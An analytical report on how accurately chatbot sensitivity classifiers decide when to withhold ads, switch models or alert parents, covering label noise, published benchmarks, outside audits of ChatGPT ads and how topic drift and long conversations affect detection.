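If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%. A classifier that is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Someone who trusted the labels would conclude that it makes nearly twice as many errors as it does.

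Labelling errors reduce measured recall far more when sensitive conversations are rare. If 50,000 of a million conversations are sensitive and labellers get 10% of each group wrong, they correctly label 45,000 conversations as sensitive but also give that label to 95,000 ordinary ones. A perfect classifier flags only the 50,000 that really are sensitive, matching 45,000 of the 140,000 "sensitive" labels, for a measured recall of 32%. Labellers would rarely get a tenth of plainly ordinary chats wrong. But if they mislabelled just 1% of them, along with 10% of the sensitive ones, the perfect classifier's measured recall would be only 83%.

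Errors of this size occur in public data. Nelson and colleagues had two clinicians reread 794 messages from a safety dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the clinicians changed 55 labels, or 6.9%. A classifier that agreed with the clinicians every time would score about 93% against the original labels. If every reply had one right answer and OpenAI's clinicians made independent mistakes, their agreement of 71% to 77% would mean an even higher error rate, with each clinician wrong 13% to 18% of the time.

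Adding labellers helps if their mistakes are independent. When three people are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This doesn't hold for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, who disagreed because they held different standards. A vote among them would mainly show which standard had two supporters on the panel.

Measured accuracy can also be too high. A classifier that reproduced all the labellers' judgements, including their mistakes, would score 100% even if 10% of the labels were wrong. Dropping disputed cases raises scores too. When judging one feature of the conversation, the language model in *AROMA* agreed with one human rater on 77% of segments and with the other on 69%. On the 79 of 100 segments where the two raters agreed, it matched them 81% of the time.

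To train Copilot's gate, Zuo and colleagues collected 30,000 labelled conversations and had GPT-5 write an explanation for each human label. They then dropped about 3,000 conversations whose explanations contradicted the label or the guideline. In one, a user wanted a family camping resort with cabins and air conditioning, and the human label was "no ad" because the user was looking for information. GPT-5 wrote that resort ads would be helpful and that the label was wrong. Dropping such cases keeps muddled reasoning out of the training data, but it may also remove hard cases that reasonable people would label differently.

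Developers sometimes blame the labels for their classifier's errors. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small safety classifier, reports that many of its false alarms were on prompts with debatable labels and concludes that the true false alarm rate is lower than the measured one. That is plausible, but rereading only the false alarms can only lower their count. A fair check would also include rereading a sample of the prompts that the classifier passed.

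### How accurate are the published classifiers?

In October 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which apply written policies. OpenAI's internal test gave models several policies for each text and counted a text as correct only if the model matched the reference label on every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for the Safety Reasoner, the model that OpenAI uses internally. If there were ten policies per text and errors on them were independent, a model would need to be right about 93% of the time on each policy to score 46.3% overall. With five policies, it would need to be right about 86% of the time. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were, so the test is useful for comparing models but can't be turned into an error rate for one policy.

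Results on public datasets are easier to interpret. OpenAI reports them as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on a moderation dataset from 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to an open-source chatbot, the larger one scored 79.3% and the smaller one 79.9%. The Safety Reasoner scored within two points of both models on each dataset, and noisy labels could easily hide differences that small.

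OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these models. Copilot's results give this some support, since its trained gate outperformed GPT-5 given written instructions. But Zuo and colleagues compared the gate only with GPT-5, so they didn't test OpenAI's claim directly.

Microsoft did not publish the gate's underlying error rates, but they can be estimated. Zuo and colleagues also report changes in balanced accuracy, which is normally the average of the share of suitable turns on which the gate allows an ad and the share of unsuitable turns on which it withholds one. If they used that definition, only one pair of starting rates fits all their figures. GPT-5 would have allowed ads on about 12% of unsuitable turns and the finished gate on about 7%, and both would have allowed them on about 95% of suitable turns. The ads on unsuitable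 turns are false positives in the paper's reversed labelling, and they are the closest equivalent to a sensitivity classifier's misses. But they include ads beside plain requests for information, so the gate's error rate in conversations about illness and grief may be higher or lower.

A separate Copilot model decides whether a particular ad fits the conversation. Microsoft collected 32,000 human labels for it and kept 30,000 after filtering. The model's rate of false positives, meaning irrelevant ads that it accepts, was 12.7% lower than GPT-5's, and the share of relevant ads it accepted was 0.8% lower. This improvement is little evidence of better judgement about sensitive topics, because a relevant ad can still be unwelcome, such as one for funeral insurance shown to someone whose father has just died.

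The Verily study does give absolute figures for a personal subject. Nelson and colleagues ran three classifiers on their own simulated messages and on the relabelled NVIDIA messages, which are mostly about suicide and self-harm.

| Classifier | Recall, Verily messages | False alarm rate, Verily messages | Recall, NVIDIA messages | False alarm rate, NVIDIA messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
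| NVIDIA's guardrail | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |

Verily's filter did almost perfectly on the messages Verily had written. On the other set, its recall stayed high, but its false alarm rate was about 18 times higher. If 2% of messages were real crises, 72% of the messages it flagged would be real crises at the first false alarm rate, but only 12% at the second. The 99% is best read as what the filter can do under favourable conditions, because most of the authors work for Verily and the messages were short, in English and without any earlier conversation.

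OpenAI's model caught 88% of crises in the NVIDIA set but fewer than half in Verily's, which also included neglect, psychosis and eating disorders. The model's categories don't cover all of those, so many of its misses were problems it wasn't designed to detect. NVIDIA's guardrail may have had an advantage on the NVIDIA set because its training data included some of those messages.

Evidence from real conversations is less favourable. Ash has a separate classifier for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind Ash, used a language model to search 20,000 sessions for possible signs of either. The classifier had flagged 456 of the sessions that the model picked out, and clinicians found 80 more that it should have flagged. If all 456 detections were correct, the classifier caught about 85% of the cases in this group. Clinicians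 did not read the sessions that the language model passed over, so the classifier may have missed others. The chatbot itself still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, which shows the value of not relying on the classifier alone.

### What do tests on harmful content tell us?

Most public benchmarks for safety classifiers test how well they identify harmful text. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 such classifiers and finds that they differ widely in how they balance misses against false alarms. Some block a lot of safe text, while others let through a lot of unsafe text. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. If 5% of prompts were unsafe, about two-thirds of the prompts it flagged would be safe.

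These benchmarks show reasonably well how accurately classifiers of this type label short English texts, and how much their results vary between datasets. They don't measure recall on sensitive but permitted content well, because they count such content as safe. The novelist, the nurse and the runner all made harmless requests, so a perfect harm classifier would flag none of them.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested classifiers on a mix of dangerous medical requests and ordinary clinical questions like the nurse's. Two small open models, Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B, each blocked more than 98% of the dangerous requests. Llama Guard also blocked 64 of the ordinary questions, or 6.4%, while ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. ShieldGemma is therefore better for a chatbot that should answer nurses. But for an ad gate that had to block ads on every medical question, Llama Guard's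 64 false alarms would be correct decisions, and the more than 900 ordinary questions it passed would be misses.

Classifiers trained to detect harm can also react to sensitive subjects. *GLiGuard* sometimes flagged harmless prompts about family gatherings or romantic interest because it misclassified mentions of a sensitive subject as endorsements of harmful behaviour. That error might help an ad gate when the subject is a bereavement, but it is too inconsistent to rely on.

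The privacy ratings that Meisenbacher and colleagues collected come closer to what a gate needs, since the texts were mostly harmless and many were personal. The researchers also had 13 language models rate the same texts. The larger models matched the average human rating closely but agreed much less with individual people. The models also tended to choose 3 or 4 on the five-point scale where people more often chose 1 or 2. But the scale measures something slightly different from sensitivity, because it defines privacy largely by whether a text could identify someone, so the runner's heart attack might get a low score because he didn't give his name.

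A company could use such a model to label conversations cheaply, and the labels would roughly reflect what people think on average, though they would lean towards caution. The gate would therefore raise some false alarms by the average person's standard. It would still miss conversations that the user considers private but most people do not.

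## What have outside tests of live products found?

Outsiders can't see the score a sensitivity classifier gives a conversation, but they can hold a conversation and record whether an ad appears under it. Since ads reached ChatGPT in February 2026, journalists, academics and marketing companies have done this hundreds of thousands of times. Most wanted to know how often ads appear and who buys them, rather than whether the classifier works.

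### How often do ads appear?

In March 2026 a reporter tested ChatGPT's mobile app for WIRED's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, loosely basing the questions on what OpenAI says people use the chatbot for. About one in five questions in a new chat drew an ad, and travel questions seemed to draw the most. The ads matched the general topic of the latest prompt. For example, a question about the gig economy drew an Uber ad about earning money on a flexible schedule. The reporter called the tests rough, but they are a useful early record of what an ordinary user might see. The article mentions no questions about illness, grief or other personal trouble, so it doesn't show how the gate handles a sensitive chat.

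Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran a much larger test for their paper *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. This was a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create simulated users and compare what a service shows them. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the team set up 91 accounts representing neighbourhoods that differed in income and racial make-up, then used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

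Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% with each extra $1,000 of median household income. If that pattern held across the whole range, an extra $50,000 would cut the odds by nearly two-thirds (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The researchers could not tell why income mattered. They found no significant link with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

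Communicate Online gives no separate result for sensitive prompts. Three of the researchers, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, wrote a summary for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026), which is also about who sees ads. Counting misses would require deciding which conversations should have had no ad, and a study of who sees ads doesn't need that step.

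Marketing companies have published very different rates for how often ChatGPT shows ads. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for the marketing platform Evertune and found ads on about 13%, ranging from 6.7% for prompts about games to 17.8% in the highest category. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports the result of a test by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software. *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, found ads on 77% of the responses it tracked.

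| Test | Date | Material | How often ads appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | March 2026 | 500 questions, loosely based on typical use | About 20% of questions in new chats |
| Robinson | June 2026 | More than 400,000 responses in 12 categories | About 13% of responses |
| Seer Interactive | July 2026 | Responses the agency tracks | 77% of responses |
| Deda | July 23, 2026 | 50,006 commercial prompts | 25.94% of prompts |
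| Lurie and colleagues | Published August 2026 | 335 prompts, more than 127,000 conversations | About 3 ads per 100 conversations |

The testers asked different questions in different months, while the pool of advertisers kept changing. Advertisers on ChatGPT can also influence where their ads rank by writing "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which they want to appear. *CHO-Bench* (2026), which reuses ads from the audit by Lurie and colleagues, found in simulations that adding hints moved an ad up the ranking by an average of between half a place and just over one place. The ads that users see can therefore change even when the gate stays the same.

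An overall ad rate is weak evidence about the gate, because a strict gate with many advertisers could produce the same 13% as a lax gate with few. A very high rate does limit the possible false alarm rate, because an ad can appear only if the gate allows it. Ads appeared on 77% of the responses that Seer Interactive tracked, so if all of those conversations were ordinary, the false alarm rate on them was at most 23%. The same calculation for Robinson's 13% gives a maximum of 87%, which is too high to be useful.

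### Ads beside healthcare questions

SE Ranking's test comes closest to covering the sensitive topics. In the United States on July 23, 2026, the company ran about 2,500 prompts in each of 20 subject areas. ChatGPT showed ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% for Google's AI Mode. For news and politics, the figures were 28.76% and 6.8%.

That is roughly 700 healthcare prompts with an ad. OpenAI promised when the ads launched that they could not appear near health, mental health or politics, but the data don't show that the gate was hardly working.

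OpenAI had loosened its rule on medical advice in April, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four rule changes between March and mid-August. If the 28.69% figure had come from February, before these changes, it would have been strong evidence that OpenAI was breaking its promise.

The prompts were also unlike the conversations that the remaining rules protect. They were commercial and mostly impersonal, closer to search engine queries than to what people tell a chatbot. Two of the published examples are "best dating apps for serious relationship" and "star ledger newspaper subscription". Prompts like these contain no mention of illness or bereavement, and each was sent on its own, so there were no earlier turns in which a user could have mentioned either.

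The category names can also mislead. Many of the "News & Politics" prompts were about subscribing to newspapers or newsletters, not about politics. The top advertiser in that category was Stannp, a direct-mail platform, and Deda suggests that the ad system was responding to concepts such as "mail" and "subscription". By SE Ranking's measure, 54.2% of the ads in the category were no closer to their prompts than ads paired with random prompts would have been.

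Google's much lower rate on healthcare doesn't mean its gate is more accurate, because Google may have a stricter policy. If someone asks which blood pressure monitor to buy and mentions nothing about themselves, OpenAI's current policy would probably allow an ad, so withholding it would be a false alarm under that policy. The AI Mode figures also come from an earlier study with the same prompts, so the two products weren't tested at the same time.

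ChatGPT does not block ads on the whole subject of health. Ads appeared slightly more often on healthcare prompts than on commercial prompts overall, and only 5% of the ads on healthcare prompts were off-topic. To avoid ads, a seriously ill user therefore depends on the classifier noticing that they have disclosed their illness, which SE Ranking did not test.

SE Ranking has an interest in these results because it sells a tool that tracks ads in both products. It had also bought ChatGPT ads and stopped after they brought few sign-ups. But the company explains its method and acknowledges that it measured how often ads appeared, not the policy decisions behind them. There is no obvious reason to doubt the counts, though the comparison with Google needs more care.

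### When no ad appears

A missing ad is even harder to interpret. ChatGPT showed ads on only 12.76% of the relationship prompts in SE Ranking's test, about half the overall rate. The topic classifier may have blocked some ads, since OpenAI's policy protects people in relationship distress. But more than half of the ads shown were off-topic, which suggests ChatGPT had few relevant ads to show.

Medicines raise the same problem. Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising* reports that pharmaceutical topics produced less than half as many ads as topics such as cars, hotels and banking. Evertune thinks the likely cause is the rules on pharmaceutical products, including OpenAI's ban on certain medical claims. Those rules limit which ads exist, so an answer could appear without an ad even if the sensitivity classifier had failed completely.

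OpenAI told the trade publication AdExchanger, for its article *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*, that ads have no set frequency and appear only when they are relevant. OpenAI also said that the explanation ChatGPT gave the reporter was wrong, so asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out why ads do or don't appear.

### Tests with staged distress

Some testers have deliberately held sensitive conversations to test alerts to parents, not ads. A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager seems to be in serious danger. Andrea Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, sent repeated, explicit messages from a linked teen account, using language that ChatGPT had indicated should lead to intervention, but no alert arrived. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old with a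 gun and a plan to do harm, which also produced no notification. Both accounts come from BrightCanary, which sells software for monitoring children's devices and so benefits when parents distrust ChatGPT's free controls.

These were not subtle messages, so the failures are worrying, but they are hard to blame on the classifier alone. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes two stages. Automatic systems look for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, then a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. When no alert arrives, a parent can't tell whether the classifier missed the messages, a reviewer decided they were not genuine, or something went wrong with the linked accounts or the delivery.

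The results also cannot give a miss rate, because repeated messages from one account are not independent trials. A single fault in the set-up, or one reviewer's early decision, could stop every alert that should have followed. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says only that the company "may" send notifications in "limited situations", which is a weaker promise than a parent might assume.

OpenAI has said it would rather risk alerting a parent when there is no real danger than stay silent. If the system works that way, explicit threats should be among the last things it misses. BrightCanary's tests are worth repeating with many accounts, by someone without a competing product.

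### What complaints reveal about false alarms

When a gate wrongly withholds an ad, people outside the company are unlikely to complain. Users did not want the ad, and advertisers cannot see the individual conversations where their ads appeared, let alone those where they did not. Complaints about false alarms therefore come from people who lost access to a model or a tool.

The complaints about GPT-4o and blocked therapy transcripts, described earlier, were about real problems, but not necessarily about false alarms. If a user writes about a parent's death and dislikes the replacement model, the classifier has correctly identified an emotional message, and the user is objecting to OpenAI's decision to switch models at all. Likewise, a security engineer who gets a weaker model when checking their own company's software will see a mistake, but the classifier may have correctly identified a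 risky type of request.

Even a perfect count of justified complaints wouldn't give a false alarm rate without knowing what share of affected users complain. Suppose a product handles 100 million ordinary conversations in a month and 1,000 people complain. If half of the affected users complained, the classifier wrongly switched 2,000 conversations, a false alarm rate of 0.002%. If only one in 2,000 complained, it wrongly switched 2 million, a rate of 2%. A company that announces every switch will also hear more complaints than one that switches silently, even if its classifier is better.

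### A test with matched pairs

An outside tester could come much closer to measuring an error rate by running pairs of chats that differ only in whether the user discloses something personal. If ads appear in only one chat of a pair, the disclosure is probably the reason.

For example, a user asks, "Which carry-on suitcase should I buy for a week in Lisbon?" In the ordinary version, the user adds that they are going to visit a brother who has just moved there, while in the personal version they are going to bury a brother who has just died there. The question is the same and the added sentences are about equally long, so both chats should be about equally attractive to a suitcase advertiser.

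A third version helps to measure false alarms. The user is going to Lisbon to give a lecture on how families grieve, but discloses no loss, and the conversation is still mainly about a suitcase. OpenAI's policy would probably allow an ad here, so a gate that blocks it is probably reacting only to the mention of grief.

Suppose a tester writes 2,000 such sets, each with a different question and disclosure, and gets these invented results:

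| Version | Chats | Ads | Ad rate | Compared with the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 100% |
| Personal | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 10% |
| Subject only | 2,000 | 420 | 21% | 70% |

Most ordinary chats get no ad, so a tester who looked only at the personal version might think that the gate missed 3% of disclosures. The ordinary version corrects for this. Let *q* be the chance that a chat receives an ad once the gate allows one, *m* the miss rate on the personal chats and *f* the false alarm rate on the ordinary ones. Then:

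ad rate in personal chats = m × q

ad rate in ordinary chats = (1 − f) × q

Dividing the first by the second cancels *q* and leaves m / (1 − f). When *f* is small, the result is almost exactly the miss rate. In the example, the ratio is 10%. Even if the gate wrongly blocked 2% of the ordinary chats, the true miss rate would be 9.8%. By the same reasoning, the gate wrongly blocked about 30% of the subject-only chats.

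The calculation assumes that the extra sentence affects only the gate. The sentence might also affect how relevant an ad seems, because ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to interpret the conversation, and such models can respond to details that should make little difference. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) used 878 matched pairs of queries and job ads, and found that a relevance model gave one job platform an average score of 65.8% and another 63.1%. A shift of that size couldn't explain a fall in the ad rate from 30% to 3%, but it could explain a little of the smaller fall to 21%. The 60 ads in the personal chats would be misplaced whether or not the assumption held.

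Several practical details would decide whether the results could be trusted:

- **Labels:** Several people should read the policy in force that week and label every chat before the test starts. If they disagree about a set, the tester should report it separately.
- **Questions:** A pilot should pick out questions that regularly draw ads. At the rate Lurie and colleagues saw, 2,000 ordinary chats would produce only about 57 ads, and a gate that missed one disclosure in ten would let through about six.
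- **Accounts:** Each account should run a mix of versions, but never two from the same set. Differences in neighbourhood income would then affect all three versions about equally.
- **Memory:** The tester should turn off memory and ad personalisation, so that a death in one chat can't affect the ads in the next. A Temporary Chat won't work because it never shows ads.
- **Age:** ChatGPT may mistake a new account for a teenager's and show it no ads at all, so each account should first receive an ad in an ordinary chat.
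- **Repeats:** The same prompt can draw an ad in one session and none in the next. The tester should run each version several times, at around the same time of day as the others.

Researchers have already used most of these methods elsewhere. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias, Hounsel and Feamster built software that wrote test ads and coordinated the volunteers who posted them on Facebook and Google around the 2018 US election. With only 477 ads, they found systematic errors in how the companies enforced their political advertising rules. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used matched simulated accounts but could deploy only 826 of the 1,120 planned. A tester should expect similar losses, which is another reason to spread the versions evenly across accounts.

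The same sets could test model switching with fewer chats, because a model answers every chat, while an ad appears only if an advertiser is interested. The tester would need a reliable way to see which model replied. Parental alerts are harder to test responsibly, since thousands of staged emergencies would take reviewers' time away from real ones. OpenAI would have to set aside test accounts and report what happened at each stage.

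A tester wouldn't need OpenAI's help to test ads. Three versions of 2,000 sets come to 6,000 chats. Running each chat five times would take 30,000 conversations, fewer than a quarter of the number Lurie and colleagues have already run.

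## What happens when a long conversation changes subject?

Most of the outside tests described so far sent ChatGPT one question at a time. Real chats can run for dozens of turns and change subject gradually or from one message to the next. Because of this *topic drift*, the gate has to detect a sensitive message and also determine how long its effect should last.

Suppose a woman spends 18 turns planning two weeks in Croatia with her children. At turn 19 she writes, "Dad's biopsy came back. It's pancreatic cancer." At turn 20 she asks, "What are the first few weeks usually like?" and at turn 21, "Should I fly home now or wait?" Then she says she needs to think about something else and asks which ferries have cabins. The chat stays on ferries, beaches and car hire until it ends at turn 40.

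The table shows when five designs would allow an ad, assuming each classifier correctly labels the text it receives. All the differences therefore come from the design.

| What the gate uses | Turns 1–18 | Turn 19 | Turns 20–21 | Turns 22–25 | Turns 26–29 | Turns 30–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last message only | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Last five turns | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
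| Whole chat | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Running summary | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Depends on summary | Depends on summary | Depends on summary |
| Last message, plus a ten-turn hold | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

A gate that reads only the last message gets two of the three sensitive turns wrong. Turn 20 doesn't mention illness, and turn 21 looks like a travel question, so an airline's ad could appear under it. Reading the chatbot's reply as well, as Copilot's gate does, would probably fix both, because the replies would discuss cancer. Researchers who study other kinds of chat have the same problem with single messages. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of a gaming platform, groups messages into 50-line conversations because the same line can be harmless or part of an attempt to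 groom a child.

A sliding window covers a fixed number of recent turns, here five. The last exchange about cancer, turn 21, drops out of the window at turn 26, and ads return. A gate that reads the whole chat always has the diagnosis in its input, so it blocks ads for the remaining 19 turns about the holiday.

With a running summary, a model updates a short note on the conversation after every turn, and the classifier reads the note along with the latest message. If a user mentions a diagnosis and then starts planning a trip, the model might soon drop the diagnosis from a note meant to help with the trip. It should keep the diagnosis if the note is written for the classifier, but then someone has to decide when to remove it.

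The right design after turn 21 isn't obvious. OpenAI's ad policy lists a family member's sensitive health condition as a reason to show no ads, and it refers to conversations, not messages, which favours blocking ads for the rest of the chat. But the policy also depends on whether the subject is central, and a subject that takes up three turns out of 40 may not be. Many people would find a cruise ad callous at turn 22, but probably very few would mind one at turn 40. For model switching, which works message by message, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) refers more narrowly to "sensitive parts of conversations".

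### How errors add up over 40 turns

Classifiers do make mistakes, and a long chat gives them more chances. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 1% of ordinary turns, and that each error is independent, meaning that a mistake on one turn makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The chance that it marks an ordinary 40-turn chat at least once is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

The same classifier would raise a false alarm in only 5% of five-turn chats. To keep false alarms to 1% of ordinary 40-turn chats, its error rate per turn would have to fall from 1% to about 0.025%. At the 1% rate, if 5% of 40-turn chats were truly sensitive, about six in seven of the chats it flagged would be ordinary.

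Misses also add up. If recall is 90% on each turn and a chat has three sensitive turns, the chance that the classifier misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A hold rule cuts this to 10%, because once the classifier catches the first sensitive turn, the hold covers the other two.

The hold also prolongs every false alarm. Under the same assumptions, the gates compare as follows:

| Gate | Sensitive chats with at least one turn let through | Ordinary chats marked at least once | Average ordinary turns blocked, out of 40 |
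|---|---|---|---|
| No hold | 27% | 33% | 0.4 |
| Ten-turn hold | 10% | 33% | 3.7 |
| Hold for the rest of the chat | 10% | 33% | 7.2 |

If the gate holds for the rest of the chat, a 1% error rate leads to an 18% loss of ordinary turns. That might be acceptable for an ad gate. It is much harder to justify for a gate that moves people to a less capable model, since an early false alarm could leave someone with weaker answers for a whole afternoon's work. The ten-turn hold protects three consecutive sensitive turns just as well and loses about half as many ordinary turns, but it could expire too soon if the user came back to the illness later and the classifier missed it.

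A company could instead make the gate wait for two marked turns in a row. That would reduce false alarms to about 0.4% of ordinary 40-turn chats, but the first sensitive turn would always get through.

In practice, errors are not independent. A chat about Croatia may keep mentioning the city of Split, and a weak classifier might repeatedly misclassify it as being about a break-up. Suppose the classifier marks half the turns in 1% of ordinary chats for reasons like this, and only 0.5% of turns in the other 99%. The average false alarm rate is still about 1%, but the share of ordinary 40-turn chats marked at least once is 19%, compared with 33% if errors were independent. Fewer people are affected, but some of them would have the feature switched off repeatedly.

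Correlated misses are more worrying. If the classifier either catches all three sensitive turns in a chat or misses all three, at least one gets through in 10% of chats with or without a hold rule, and the share of chats in which all three get through rises from 0.1% to 10%. The Croatia chat is close to this case because if a last-message classifier misses the biopsy at turn 19, nothing in her next two messages will start the hold.

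A gate that reads the whole chat makes especially correlated errors from turn to turn, because at turn 30 it rereads the previous 29 turns. The 33% figure therefore best fits a gate that reads only the last message.

Some systems score each turn and then combine the scores into one for the whole chat. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tests such a formula for detecting attempts to manipulate a chatbot over several turns. On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 ordinary chats (1.2%). It avoids false alarms partly by giving little weight to isolated signals, and it flagged none of a separate set of 60 conversations that each had one suspicious turn among harmless ones. That is sensible for attacks, where one odd phrase means little, but an ad gate built the same way would miss the biopsy. Harmless opening turns also diluted the score in 15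 of the 54 attacks the formula missed, and the woman's chat begins with 18 such turns.

### Does a longer text make the classifier worse?

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages give an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI attributed this to the chatbot's safety training, parts of which may degrade as a conversation grows. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe a text is, but didn't link this to conversation length.

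Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations" on a new set of chats chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That is a good result for such difficult chats, but like the company's other results from that month, it measures the chatbot's replies, not the accuracy of a gate.

The best evidence on classifiers themselves comes from tests with harmful text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in longer harmless texts and ran 15 safety classifiers on them. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall fell from roughly 73% to 23%. Their average performance on harmless text barely changed, so the extra length mostly caused misses. A few classifiers also began giving some unusable answers. WildGuard, for example, returned an unreadable verdict on 40% of the longest texts.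 A gate would need a default for those cases.

Most of this filler came from Wikipedia. When Chen and colleagues used real chatbot conversations instead, the average recall of six classifiers fell from 69% at about 250 words to 44% at 2,000 and 30% at 8,000. The Croatia chat would reach 8,000 words if each message and its reply totaled 200 words.

To test whether length itself was the problem, the researchers also filled the long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell much less, from 85% to 68%, so most of the earlier drop came from diluting the harmful passage with harmless text. The classifiers are language models, which give each part of a text a weight, called attention, when classifying it. In the six classifiers that the researchers examined closely, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five as harmless text was added around it.

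The classifiers also detected a passage more easily at the start or end of a text than in the middle, and in prompts of 16,000 words the gap was 31 percentage points. At turn 19 the diagnosis is the last thing in the chat, so a whole-chat classifier has a good chance of detecting it. By turn 40 it is almost exactly in the middle. The "Blocked" in the last column of the first table is therefore optimistic, because the gate could detect the diagnosis at turn 19 and miss it by turn 40. Recall was also two to four points lower when the surrounding text was about an unrelated subject, so the cancer diagnosis may be a little harder to detect among messages about ferries than in a long chat about health.

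These tests used harmful content, and the drops might be larger or smaller for illness or grief. The drops also varied a lot by classifier. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fell only from 84% to 69%, while ShieldGemma fell from 41% to zero. But dilution is a problem for any classifier that has to find one important sentence in a long text, so it probably affects sensitivity classifiers too.

The simplest remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately and mark the whole text if any piece is marked. In a test with real conversations as filler, a version that adjusted the size of the pieces raised the average F1 score from 47% to 71%. However, about half the texts in that test were harmful. In live traffic nearly all texts would be ordinary, and each piece is another chance of a false alarm, so false alarms would add up as they do in the 40-turn chat.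 Checking in pieces also takes more computing power and removes the context needed to understand a question like "Should I fly home now or wait?"

### Can software tell when the subject has changed?

A gate could avoid some of these problems if it detected where each subject begins and ends. It could then read only the messages on the current subject, which would limit dilution, and lift the hold when the user moves on. Researchers call this task dialogue topic segmentation, but mostly study it for other purposes, such as analysing meetings and customer service calls.

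The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a change of subject. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites two descriptions of Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations that last about six minutes each. Each call covers one or two topics according to one description, but about eight, each lasting around 12 turns, according to the other, which is based on 215 calls. According to the paper, people talk differently to chatbots, so neither count applies directly to chatbot conversations.

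*Def-DTS* (2025) gives a language model explicit categories to choose from. If one person says that pets are cute and the other says that huskies are hard to look after, the second person is developing the topic, which doesn't count as a change. Introducing a related but different topic counts as a change, and so does switching to something else entirely. Under this scheme, turn 21 probably counts as developing the conversation about her father, even though its only concrete word is about flying.

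*Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix, 2026) tested ten language models on conversations made by joining pieces of different ones. The models had to say at each turn whether the user had changed the subject. OpenAI's o3 did best on conversations made of factual questions, with an F1 score of 0.97 for detecting changes, but scored only 0.76 on casual chat. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.62 on factual questions and 0.55 on casual chat. Most models did worse when the change came later in the conversation.

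The models also had to list which earlier turns were still relevant. On casual chat, GPT-4o mini kept at least one old turn at every change of subject, although it detected most of the changes. An ad gate that did this would still treat the ferry questions as part of the conversation about cancer. Phrases that announced the change raised Llama's score on casual chat from 0.55 to 0.77, so a change announced with "back to Croatia" should be easier to detect than an unannounced ferry question.

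All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best current ones would probably do better. But a company that has to check every turn is likely to use something small and cheap. *CobSeg* (2026) presents a compact model trained to find topic boundaries, which needs no large language model once it is in use. The topic changes in the Netflix test were all abrupt, because the researchers made them by joining separate conversations. They resemble the change at turn 19, but not a gradual move from travel insurance to a parent's health over six or seven messages.

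Even perfect segmentation would not determine when the gate should allow ads again. At turn 22 the subject has changed, but the woman learned three turns earlier that her father has cancer. Segmentation suits a rule about subjects better than a rule about vulnerable people, and OpenAI's policy includes elements of both.

### How late does the gate switch?

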